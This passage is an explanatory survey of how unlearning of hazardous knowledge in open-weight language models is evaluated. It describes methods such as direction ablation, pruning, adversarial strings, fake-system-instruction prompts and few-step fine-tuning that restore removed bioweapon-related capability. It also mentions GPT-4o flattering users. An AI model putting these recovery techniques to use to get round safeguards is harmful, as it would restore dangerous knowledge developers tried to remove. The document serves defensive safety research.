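# White-box evaluation of machine unlearning in open-weight language models

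## What is machine unlearning, and why is it tested on open-weight models?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills and keeps the rest. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, stores everything it has learned in its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training to make the model better at predicting text. Nobody can find and delete a fact in the weights as they would a row in a database, because each fact is spread across many weights that also serve other purposes. Most unlearning methods therefore train the model a little further, with an objective that makes it worse at the unwanted material.

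An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, such as DeepSeek R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Evaluators can therefore run white-box tests on it, which read or change the weights or the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes between input and output. A black-box test, which only sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, is not enough, because someone who wants the removed knowledge back can also read and change the weights and activations.

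### Removing data and removing capabilities

Unlearning first attracted interest as a way to comply with privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their data deleted, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, take that right to cover information in a model's training samples. Copyright was a similar motive, since language models can reproduce passages from books they were trained on. In both cases, the aim is to remove the influence of particular data on the model.

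This aim is demanding because a model can reveal information about its training data without repeating it. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, give the example of a medical diagnosis model that has unlearned a patient's record. If an outsider can still detect that the record was in the training set, they can connect the patient with the disease.

The other aim, and the main subject here, is to remove a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. Capability removal must stop anyone from recovering the hazardous knowledge, but unlike data removal, it doesn't need to hide that the model was trained on virology papers. The developer also has no complete list of the relevant documents, since hazardous knowledge may come from thousands of sources, many of them harmless when read alone. An unlearning method therefore has to work from a sample and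 generalise to the whole domain.

The two aims also call for different standards of proof. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of the field up to mid-2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) match each kind of unwanted content with the weakest defence worth having. For copyrighted text, they accept suppression of the output, because the typical adversary prompts the model to show that it recites a protected passage. For hazardous knowledge, they ask for true forgetting, because a determined adversary may have the weights.

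### The retrained model as a yardstick

For either aim, an unlearning method needs a forget set, which is the material the model should lose, and usually a retain set, which is the material on which its performance should stay the same. In principle, the retain set for data removal is all the remaining training data, while for capability removal researchers usually use only a sample of harmless text.

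One method of unlearning is certain to work, which is to train a new model from scratch on all the data except the forget set. But training a large model is expensive, and each new deletion request could require doing it again. Lee and colleagues point out that the GDPR's 30-day limit prevents a company from handling two requests together if they arrive 31 days apart.

So the retrained model serves mostly as a yardstick for cheaper methods. *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (2022) sets out the comparison formally. Let A be a training procedure and D a dataset. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so A(D) is a probability distribution over possible weights and not a single model. An unlearning procedure R takes the dataset, the trained model and the forget set D<sub>f</sub>. It achieves exact unlearning if

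$$R(D, A(D), D_f) \;\overset{d}{=}\; A(D \setminus D_f),$$

where the sign in the middle means "has the same distribution as". An adversary who examined the unlearned model could then not tell it from one that had never met the forget set. The basic methods used on language models offer no such guarantee. They are approximate, and someone has to check how close they come.

Two benchmarks make that check practical for data removal. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, so that no existing model could have been trained on them. A researcher first fine-tunes a model on all 200 authors, then tries to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 of them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a comparatively small dataset. The researcher compares the result with a second copy of the original model,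 fine-tuned only on the authors to be kept. Making that copy takes far less computation than training a language model from scratch.

To compare the two copies, Maini and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to several wrong answers relative to a correct one, for every question in the forget set. They then ran a statistical test on the two sets of ratios. They tried four simple unlearning methods. When the task was to forget two authors, the test could distinguish every resulting model from the yardstick at the usual 5% threshold. With larger forget sets, some models passed, but they had become useless for other purposes.

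MUSE tests unlearning on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Lee and colleagues score each method on six criteria. Three concern the owner of the data: the model should not recite the text, know facts from it, or show signs that it was in the training set. The other three concern the company that runs the model: the method should preserve general performance, handle large forget sets, and work for repeated requests. They tested eight methods on models with 7 billion parameters. Most reduced recitation and factual knowledge to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage about what had been in the training set.

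That leakage can come from unlearning too much as well as too little. A model that was never trained on a news article assigns it a moderately low probability. If unlearning pushes the probability far below that level, the abnormal score reveals that the article was unlearned. This failure matters a lot when the goal is to protect privacy, but little when the goal is to remove knowledge about bioweapons.

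*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard benchmark for capability removal, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Specialists wrote its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to, is close to or is a component of the most dangerous information, so that the test could be published without revealing that information itself.

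Li and colleagues tested whether WMDP is a good proxy for hazardous knowledge by using 122 biology questions that their experts had removed from the benchmark as too sensitive. A 7-billion-parameter model scored about the same on these questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence for the proxy, though it comes from one model and one unlearning method. A low WMDP score probably means that a model lacks knowledge a weapon-builder would need, but a high score doesn't show that the model can combine its facts into a working plan.

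Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, prefer WMDP to the other two benchmarks because it tests knowledge that the model picked up in its original training. TOFU and MUSE both begin by fine-tuning a model on the material that it will later have to forget, and Fan and colleagues found that this step alone makes the model substantially worse at following instructions. The drawback of WMDP is that most published models have no retrained version to compare with. Such a version would have to be trained with hazardous biology kept out of the data from the start, an approach known as data filtering. Studies that use WMDP have therefore tended to count unlearning as a success when accuracy falls to about 25%, the level of random guessing over four options, while general ability holds up. This is much weaker evidence than a match with a retrained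 model.

### How the basic methods work

Language models learn by reducing their prediction loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text that actually follows. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. L<sub>f</sub> is the average loss on the forget set, and L<sub>r</sub> is the average loss on the retain set.

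**Gradient ascent** runs this process backwards on the forget set. The program minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = -L_f,$$

which pushes the loss up, in the hope of undoing what training did. An early study, *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), found that this was enough to make models forget chosen passages of private text, with little or no damage to the larger models' general performance.

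Later experiments with gradient ascent had worse results. Zhang and colleagues describe a "catastrophic collapse", in which general performance drops quickly to zero and the model starts to produce gibberish. This happens because prediction loss has no upper limit, so the objective has no minimum and training never converges. Even after the model has stopped predicting a forget-set answer, the gradient for that answer stays roughly the same size, and each step moves the weights further from their original values.

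**Gradient difference** adds a counterweight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = -L_f + \alpha L_r.$$

The program now raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, with α setting the weight of the retain set. Maini and colleagues used α = 1 and found that methods with access to a retain set did better than those without. The forget-set term still has no lower bound.

**Negative preference optimisation**, or NPO, deals with that term directly. Zhang and colleagues borrowed it from a technique for training chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers, and kept only the worse answers, namely the forget set. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss, averaged over the forget set, is

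$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where β is a positive number that the researcher chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero. Differentiating it gives the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r<sup>β</sup>/(1 + r<sup>β</sup>). At the start r equals 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods behave identically. As the model forgets, r shrinks and the multiplier goes to zero.

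For example, suppose β is 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues used, and a passage has 100 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). If unlearning has halved the probability of every token, r is 2<sup>−100</sup> and r<sup>β</sup> is about one thousandth, so the brake has reduced the push on that passage to about one five-hundredth of its original strength. With β close to zero, the brake disappears and NPO turns back into gradient ascent. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results when forgetting half of TOFU's authors, when other methods struggled with a tenth. On MUSE, NPO was among the most effective methods at removing memorised text, but it still caused a sharp drop in general performance.

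**Representation misdirection for unlearning**, or RMU, leaves the model's predictions alone and goes for its activations. Li and colleagues designed it alongside WMDP. Before training starts, the program draws a random direction u and keeps it fixed. It then picks one layer of the network (a model processes text through a stack of layers) and computes two losses there:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,u \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert^2.$$

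M(t) is the activations at that layer when the new or old version of the model processes token t, and c sets how large the new activations should be. The forget loss pulls the activations on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless vector, which later layers process poorly. The retain loss keeps the activations on harmless text close to their old values. RMU minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, and it updates only three layers.

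Li and colleagues used hazardous biology from research papers and cybersecurity material from GitHub as forget sets, and general text from Wikipedia as the retain set. They left chemistry out of the unlearning experiments because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage to general ability. The accuracies below are percentages before and after RMU. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam over many academic subjects, measures general knowledge.

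| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

These results are impressive compared with those of the three older methods that Li and colleagues ran on Zephyr-7B, which removed less of the targeted knowledge and did far more damage to general ability. One of them lowered MMLU accuracy to 40.7% and still left biology accuracy at 50.2%. The newer method lowered the overall MMLU score only slightly, but it did some unintended damage, since accuracy on introductory virology and computer security fell steeply.

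The unlearned models also resisted a first round of attacks. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for strings of text that would make Yi-34B answer one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. With only two prompts, the test illustrates this resistance more than it measures it. Li and colleagues also wrote that since RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

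### Why researchers test open-weight models

Li and colleagues deliberately excluded fine-tuning attacks. They had closed models in mind, which customers use through an online interface that the company controls. The company can apply unlearning as the last step before serving the model. For open-weight models, they concede that WMDP unlearning does not address relearning, in which someone fine-tunes an unlearned model to restore the removed performance.

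Relearning is the obvious attack to try on an open-weight model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with the weights can easily switch off filters that screen questions and answers, and can undo safety training by fine-tuning. Thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards are already in circulation. The developer cannot see users make these changes and cannot recall the model afterwards. Tests that only use prompts therefore miss the threat that matters most, yet Shankar and colleagues find that most published evaluations of unlearning assume an adversary who can only prompt the model.

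Casper and colleagues also hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. If they are right, an unlearned capability can always be restored, so it is more useful to measure the attack budget, meaning the data, training steps, computing power and tuning needed to restore it. An evaluator can only measure this budget by carrying out the attack.

Researchers also test unlearning on open-weight models because they have more access to them. Outside researchers can send prompts to a closed model and can sometimes fine-tune it on the company's terms, but they can rarely read its activations or choose how its weights change. Independent work that requires this access has to use models with public weights. Casper and colleagues mention DeepSeek R1, whose release let outside researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

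Public weights also let other people repeat a test. Fan and colleagues compared twelve unlearning methods on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and published their code and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the models' weights. Anyone who suspects that their attacks were too weak can download the same models and run stronger ones. An open-weight release is permanent, which makes it risky but also lets later researchers test the same model. A company can replace a hosted model at any time, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluations found that the model flattered users and encouraged self-harm.

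Finally, results on open models may carry over to closed ones. Weights can leak or be stolen, and a thief can then attack a closed model in the same ways as an open one. Companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, and Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies showing how easily fine-tuning removes safeguards used such services. This is the weakest of the reasons, at least for fine-tuning services, because the company sees the customer's training data, can refuse a job, and can run unlearning again on the result before giving the customer access. Someone experimenting on downloaded weights faces none of these protections, so an attack that works there may fail against a service. Stolen weights lack these protections too, so open models are a much closer comparison for theft, although researchers usually test smaller models than the ones companies sell.

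### Hidden or removed

Suppose a model answers 75% of WMDP's biology questions correctly before unlearning and 27% afterwards. The knowledge may have been removed, so that the weights no longer encode it. Or it may be hidden, meaning that the weights still encode it but a change elsewhere in the network keeps it from reaching the output. Hidden knowledge is a plausible result of RMU, because the method scrambles activations in a few layers and leaves most of the network unchanged.

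Hiding knowledge may be enough for a closed model behind a well-guarded interface, but in an open-weight model, an afternoon of fine-tuning could restore hidden knowledge that took months of training to learn. Shankar and colleagues treat whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it as the central unresolved question about unlearning in language models. No method they reviewed matches a model retrained without the forget set. The natural test is to fine-tune the unlearned model and see whether the lost performance returns. However, the model may relearn the knowledge from the fine-tuning data, so a recovered score does not by itself prove that the knowledge was still in the weights.

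## What does access to the weights allow an evaluator to do?

Fine-tuning is the most drastic test that public weights make possible. An evaluator can also read a model's activations while it processes a question, inspect individual vectors in the weights, disturb the activations as the model runs, or delete small parts of the network. These gentler tests give the model little or no chance to learn anything new, but they also miss more of the knowledge that remains after unlearning.

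Until 2024, researchers rarely used access to the weights to test unlearned language models. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 17 earlier studies and found that two had searched the activations for leftover knowledge and one had tried fine-tuning. They then tested Who's Harry Potter, a well-known unlearned model that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich made in 2023. Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight chatbot from Meta, on text in which generic wording replaced everything specific to the Harry Potter books. By GPT-4's grading of its continuations of Potter-themed passages, the model had lost 77% of its familiarity with the books.

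### Reading the activations

The simplest white-box tool is a linear probe. The evaluator runs the model on a set of questions, records the activations h at one layer, and trains a small classifier to predict the correct answer from a weighted sum, w·h + b. The probe's accuracy on new questions shows how much information about the correct answers it can extract from the activations. Training the probe does not change the model's weights.

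To test Who's Harry Potter, Lynch and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,239 trivia questions, gave each a right and a wrong answer, and trained one probe per layer. When the wrong answers were easy to spot, the probes did as well on the unlearned model as on the original, and better than the original model did when it answered the questions itself. When the wrong answers were plausible and came from the Potter world, the probes did slightly worse on the unlearned model than on the original. This second result is better evidence, because a reader could rule out many of the easy wrong answers without knowing the books, and it also suggests that most of the knowledge was still there. Lynch and colleagues also tried probes that look for a direction separating the two answers without labels for which is correct, but the results were erratic across layers.

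In this case, a probe wasn't needed to find the remaining knowledge. The unlearned model answered two-choice trivia questions almost as well as the original model, and short-answer questions slightly better. GPT-4 had given higher familiarity grades for Potter-specific vocabulary, which the fine-tuning had trained the model to avoid.

A successful probe shows that the information reaches that layer, though not that the model can use it. A failed probe is much weaker evidence that the information is gone. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using the logit lens, a kind of probe that needs no training. A language model multiplies the activations at its last layer by a matrix to get a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same matrix at earlier layers, and the evaluator compares the scores for the letters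 A, B, C and D. In the original Zephyr-7B, the right answers to WMDP's biology questions became readable at layer 19. After RMU, the best layer gave an accuracy of 31.8%, not far above chance. The same study recovered nearly all of the knowledge by other means, so the failed probe did not show that RMU had erased it.

More powerful probes find more of the knowledge that remains after unlearning. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the model's output matrix for each layer to write out the answers to 80% of the forget-set questions, then tested these decoders on the other 20%. One of their models, a LLaMA-2-7B that had unlearned a set of news articles with NPO, answered "2004" to a question whose correct answer was 2005, but the decoder three layers earlier produced the correct year.

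RMU did particularly badly in this test. On Zephyr-7B, the trained decoders recovered more from it than from NPO, although RMU had lower multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP biology and had passed the linear probes in the original WMDP study. Reisizadeh and colleagues explain that disrupting the ranking of the four answer letters at one position is enough to make a model fail a multiple-choice question, and may leave the rest of its activations readable.

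They also give a mathematical reason why knowledge can be present in the activations without affecting the output. The model computes its token scores as WR + b, where R stands for the last activations, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If Wv has the same value for every token, for some direction v, then moving R along v changes all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities the same. The network can therefore encode information along v without affecting the output.

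The general result allows for small deviations. Let ε be the largest amount by which the entries of Wv differ from a common value. Let S be the sensitive fact, Z the next token and C the text so far. If S determines the average position μ<sub>S</sub> of the activations along v, with Gaussian noise of variance τ² around it, then

$$I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right).$$

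I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and N measures how widely μ<sub>S</sub> spreads across different facts. Training can shrink ε, and with it the leak in the output, without changing the amount of information in R. The theorem proves that this can happen, not that NPO or RMU works this way, and it covers only the last step of the network.

A trained decoder can memorise its training data. For LLaMA-2-7B, the evaluator fits an output matrix of about 130 million parameters to answers from the forget set. TOFU has 20 questions on each invented author, so splitting the data by question can put the same author in both the training and test sets. The decoder may then learn during training part of what it later seems to find in the model. Training the same decoder on a model that never saw the forget set would show how much it can learn this way.

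Activations can also reveal that unlearning took place. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports that a simple classifier can detect unlearning from a model's outputs, even when the prompts are unrelated to the forget set, and that these traces originate in the intermediate activations. An attacker could use the traces to pick a target, but they are not evidence that the knowledge survives.

### Inspecting the weights

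An evaluator can also examine the weights without prompting the model. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Hong, Yu and colleagues looked for what they call concept vectors. A layer adds vectors stored in its weights to the activations. Multiplying such a vector by the output matrix gives a ranked list of tokens. If the top tokens are, say, names and places from one series of novels, the vector probably encodes that series.

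Hong and colleagues collected hundreds of such concepts in two open-weight models, ran existing unlearning methods on them, and found that the concept vectors barely changed. The methods mostly kept the models from using the vectors during inference. Hong and colleagues then damaged the vectors directly, which removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. This step ruled out the possibility that the vectors were irrelevant to what the models know.

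An intact concept vector is therefore good evidence of hidden knowledge, but a changed one is weaker evidence of removal because the model may also store the same facts elsewhere. The search also depends on the concept having its own vocabulary, as a fictional wizard does. A skill such as finding faults in software is harder to recognise from a list of words.

### Disturbing the model while it runs

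Access to the weights helps even with attacks that only use prompts, because the attacker can compute gradients that show which tokens to change. In the original WMDP study, one such search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), failed against RMU. Łucki and colleagues attribute the failure to how the search was done. RMU adds noise to the activations as soon as the model recognises hazardous text, which makes the gradients a poor guide. They therefore placed the adversarial string before the question instead of after it, to keep the model from recognising the topic, and gave early tokens more weight in the loss. The best strings, optimised on only six questions, raised the RMU model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 29.9% to 53.9%.

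A more direct approach is to change the model's internal vectors instead of the words in its prompt. A language model first converts each token into a vector called an embedding. The evaluator can add a small vector to the embeddings, or to the activations at a later layer, and use gradients to find the addition that raises accuracy most. But with enough freedom, a perturbation can force a model to output anything, including answers it never learned. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, guard against this by training a single perturbation of limited size on 64 questions and applying it to all the others. One small perturbation can't contain the answers to a thousand different questions, so a rise in accuracy has to come mainly from the weights. If accuracy doesn't rise, the knowledge may be gone, or the search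 may have been too weak or aimed at the wrong layer.

Removing a direction is simpler still, because it needs no search. Łucki and colleagues ran the original and the unlearned model on forget-set questions and averaged the activations of each at every layer. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction d. As the unlearned model runs, they subtract the part of its activations that lies along d:

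$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d.$$

This raised the RMU model's accuracy on WMDP biology to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. RMU's vulnerability makes sense because it works by pushing activations towards one fixed vector. The NPO model rose only to 45.1%, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 52.1% to 45.6%. The technique is more useful as a test than as an attack, since someone who has the original model has no reason to attack the unlearned one. However, Łucki and colleagues also developed a version that doesn't need the original.

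If removing one direction from an unlearned model's activations fails to recover the forgotten knowledge, removing a different one may still succeed. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a project write-up on LessWrong, reports both outcomes for a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearned with a variant of RMU. Deleting the direction behind the model's refusals cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 0% but did not change its WMDP score. Deleting the direction separating its activations on forget-set prompts from the original model's raised WMDP accuracy from 34.3% to 57.9%, compared with 73.2% for the original. Deleting random directions had no significant effect, so the recovery was not just a result of damaging the unlearned model.

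The write-up also examined the models' explanations of their answers. Only 40% to 47% of the answers that changed after the intervention came with reasoning that supported the correct choice. The share was just 60% to 63% among answers that were right all along, so unlearning itself had caused much of the confused reasoning. An NPO model's accuracy rose from 26.6% to 56.4% even though it produced incoherent text whatever the question. These samples are small, but Łucki and colleagues noticed something similar with their adversarial strings, which restored multiple-choice accuracy without always restoring a usable chatbot. A higher WMDP score after an attack shows that the weights still encode something about the right answers, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker would get useful help.

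### Deleting weights and fine-tuning

Pruning sets chosen weights to zero. Łucki and colleagues scored each part of an unlearned model by how much it mattered for forget-set text and for general knowledge, then deleted the parts that mattered only for forget-set text. Zeroing 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its accuracy on WMDP biology to 54.0%, and zeroing 2.0% of the NPO model's raised it to 40.4%. Deleting weights adds no information, so any knowledge that returns must have been in the remaining weights. If none returns, the evaluator may have deleted the wrong weights, or the unlearning method may have spread its changes too widely for a small cut to undo.

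Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. The cheaper alternative, LoRA, leaves each original matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

The rank r sets how thin LoRA's two matrices are, and α scales the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Lynch and colleagues used LoRA with rank 8 on a single graphics card to fine-tune Who's Harry Potter on excerpts from the first three books. After 8,000 sentences, roughly a tenth of the series, the model's familiarity score was close to that of the original Llama-2.

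This result is hard to interpret because the model had just been trained again on a good part of Harry Potter. Fine-tuning on less data, or on unrelated data, makes the result clearer. Łucki and colleagues brought the RMU model back to 62.4% with five examples from the forget set, and to 61.6% with ten examples from the retain set. Neither sample could contain the answers to WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. Other researchers fine-tune on one part of the forgotten facts and test on a separate part. If fine-tuning fails to restore the knowledge, the evaluator has learned only that this attack budget was not enough.

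Łucki and colleagues ran all these tests on the same three versions of Zephyr-7B. One used RMU, one used NPO, and the third was trained to refuse questions on the same topics with direct preference optimisation, a standard technique. Refusal training does not aim to remove knowledge. The figures are percentages on WMDP biology.

| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
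| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Adversarial string | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Direction removal | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Pruning | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |

RMU looks like the most thorough of the three methods under the logit lens, but every other attack recovered more from it than from the model that had only learned to refuse. NPO held up best against those other attacks, though its MMLU accuracy was six points below the original model's before any attack.

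Łucki and colleagues propose a strict standard under which unlearning has failed if even one method recovers substantial accuracy, either without changing the weights or by changing them with data largely unrelated to the target. I think this is the right standard for open-weight models, where the attacker chooses the method.

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues combined most of these tools in one experiment. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, targeting hazardous biology, and saved eight checkpoints at even intervals during each run. They also included a public checkpoint made with TAR, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, for a total of 65 models.

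The researchers attacked every model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt: two gradient-guided searches, a search guided by how probable the text is, prompts written by another language model, and one prompt written by hand. Of the other six, which they call model tampering attacks, one perturbed the embeddings, one perturbed the activations at layer 5, one pruned 15% of the weights, and three fine-tuned the model. The fine-tuning attacks were LoRA on Wikipedia text, LoRA on biology papers, and full fine-tuning on biology papers.

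To compare the methods before any attack, Che and colleagues defined an unlearning score. For an original model M and an unlearned model M′,

$$S(M') = \frac{[W(M) - W(M')] - [U(M) - U(M')]}{W(M) - W_{\text{rand}}}.$$

W is accuracy on WMDP biology, and W<sub>rand</sub> is the accuracy of random guessing. U is general usefulness, a weighted average of scores on three tests. MMLU and AGIEval, which are multiple-choice exams, count for a quarter each, and MT-Bench, which grades long written answers, counts for half. The original model scores 0, and a model that guesses at random on hazardous biology but is otherwise as useful as the original scores 1.

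Representation rerouting, which trains a model so that its activations on hazardous text are at right angles to their original direction, scored highest. It lowered WMDP accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and usefulness by only 0.01, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or 0.96. The table gives the best checkpoint for five of the eight methods. ELM (erasure of language memory) trains a model to imitate one without knowledge of the subject.

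| Model | WMDP biology | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

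The two middle columns are the strongest argument in this literature for white-box testing. Five prompt attacks raised the accuracy of the representation rerouting model by two percentage points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40. Under the same kind of attack, ELM returned to the original model's accuracy. Only TAR's accuracy stayed low, and that model could barely write fluent text. The unlearning score doesn't reveal these weaknesses because it is measured before any attack.

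Recovery was also fast. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning undid the best methods within 16 steps, although four of the nine fine-tuning runs in their list of settings took 25 to 50. A single step of full fine-tuning on 64 examples from the retain set, which consists of harmless biology papers, raised WMDP accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The gradient-guided prompt searches needed thousands of passes through the model and achieved much less.

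### What the attacks have in common

Che and colleagues measured how much each of 11 attacks raised each model's WMDP accuracy, which gave each model a point in an 11-dimensional space. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular axes along which such points spread out most, and gave more weight to models with higher unlearning scores. Three axes accounted for 89% of the variation. They would have accounted for far less if the attacks had exploited 11 unrelated weaknesses.

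The first axis mainly separates fine-tuning on biology papers from everything else. In a separate analysis, pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia behaved much like the prompt attacks that don't use gradients. The prompt attacks were also highly correlated with one another (0.78 to 0.97). An evaluator with limited time would therefore learn more from adding one attack of a different type than from adding a sixth kind of prompt.

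The 89% figure probably overstates how much the attacks have in common. The 65 models come from only a few training runs, and an early checkpoint has lost little knowledge for any attack to restore. Differences in training progress would therefore make the attacks' results correlate, even if the attacks exploit different mechanisms.

Che and colleagues also tested whether developers could use tampering to anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. They compared the better of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers with the best of the five prompt attacks, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. They repeated the comparison with a secret prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Only the authors affiliated with the institute knew how the attack worked. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on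 60 of the 65 models.

Fine-tuning is therefore a useful stress test even for a closed model. It gives a cautious estimate, but the five exceptions show that this is not a guarantee. The results also seem to generalize better to new attacks than to new subjects. When the institute replaced WMDP with its own biology evaluation, most tampering results were poor predictors of the models' performance.

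The main limit is that every model descends from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently, and the experiment doesn't show how the results change with model size. They repeated it with nine versions of the same model, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, and three axes explained 96% of the variation, but nine data points provide only weak confirmation. The strongest fine-tuning attacks also trained the models on biology papers, some of them from the forget set, so the models may have newly learned some of the knowledge they appeared to recover.

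### What prompts alone can find

Prompt attacks can still expose weak unlearning. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) scores each method by the highest accuracy that any of its varied prompt attacks achieves, which improves on asking each question once. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) describes a study that used only prompts, and *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

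In one study, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU's 200 invented authors, then used four methods to make it forget two of those authors. The methods scored between 0.765 and 0.999 on TOFU's standard statistical comparison, where 1 means a close match with a model that was never trained on the two authors. A second language model then rewrote the 40 questions about them in eight styles, including role-play, appeals to authority and multiple choice, and revised the prompts that failed. A third model graded from 0 to 1 how much of the correct answer each response revealed. A score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

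By this measure, the attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against NPO and 84.3% against RMU, with the other two methods in between. They succeeded 87.5% of the time against the unprotected base model. Appeals to authority and fake system instructions worked best, and multiple choice worked worst. Translating the questions into seven other languages produced leaks in only 2.95% of cases, but Gupta and colleagues measured these leaks by word overlap, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

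Prompts did far better here than in the experiment by Che and colleagues, where none of the best checkpoints rose above 0.39. Several differences between the tests could explain this. Gupta and colleagues adapted their prompts to individual questions, while Che and colleagues looked for one string that worked on all of them. The invented authors were also a recent addition to the model Gupta and colleagues tested, and a partly correct answer counted as a leak. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the prompt search that Gupta and colleagues used, found that how readily a model relearns only weakly predicts whether prompts will succeed. This is compatible with fine-tuning beating prompts on 64 of the 65 models, because the two methods can still rank the models differently.

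The success rates need some caution. When a person checked ten of the responses, the automatic scoring was right on seven. It had counted two wrong answers as leaks and missed one real leak that scored just below the threshold. A bigger problem is that a model may simply guess the right answer. In the paper's main example, a prompt gets a model to name the birthplace of an invented author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The answer is Kuwait City, which a model could guess from the name. Running the same prompts on a model that had never trained on the two authors would show how many of the other successes could also be guesses.

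## Does recovery show that knowledge was hidden, or that it was taught again?

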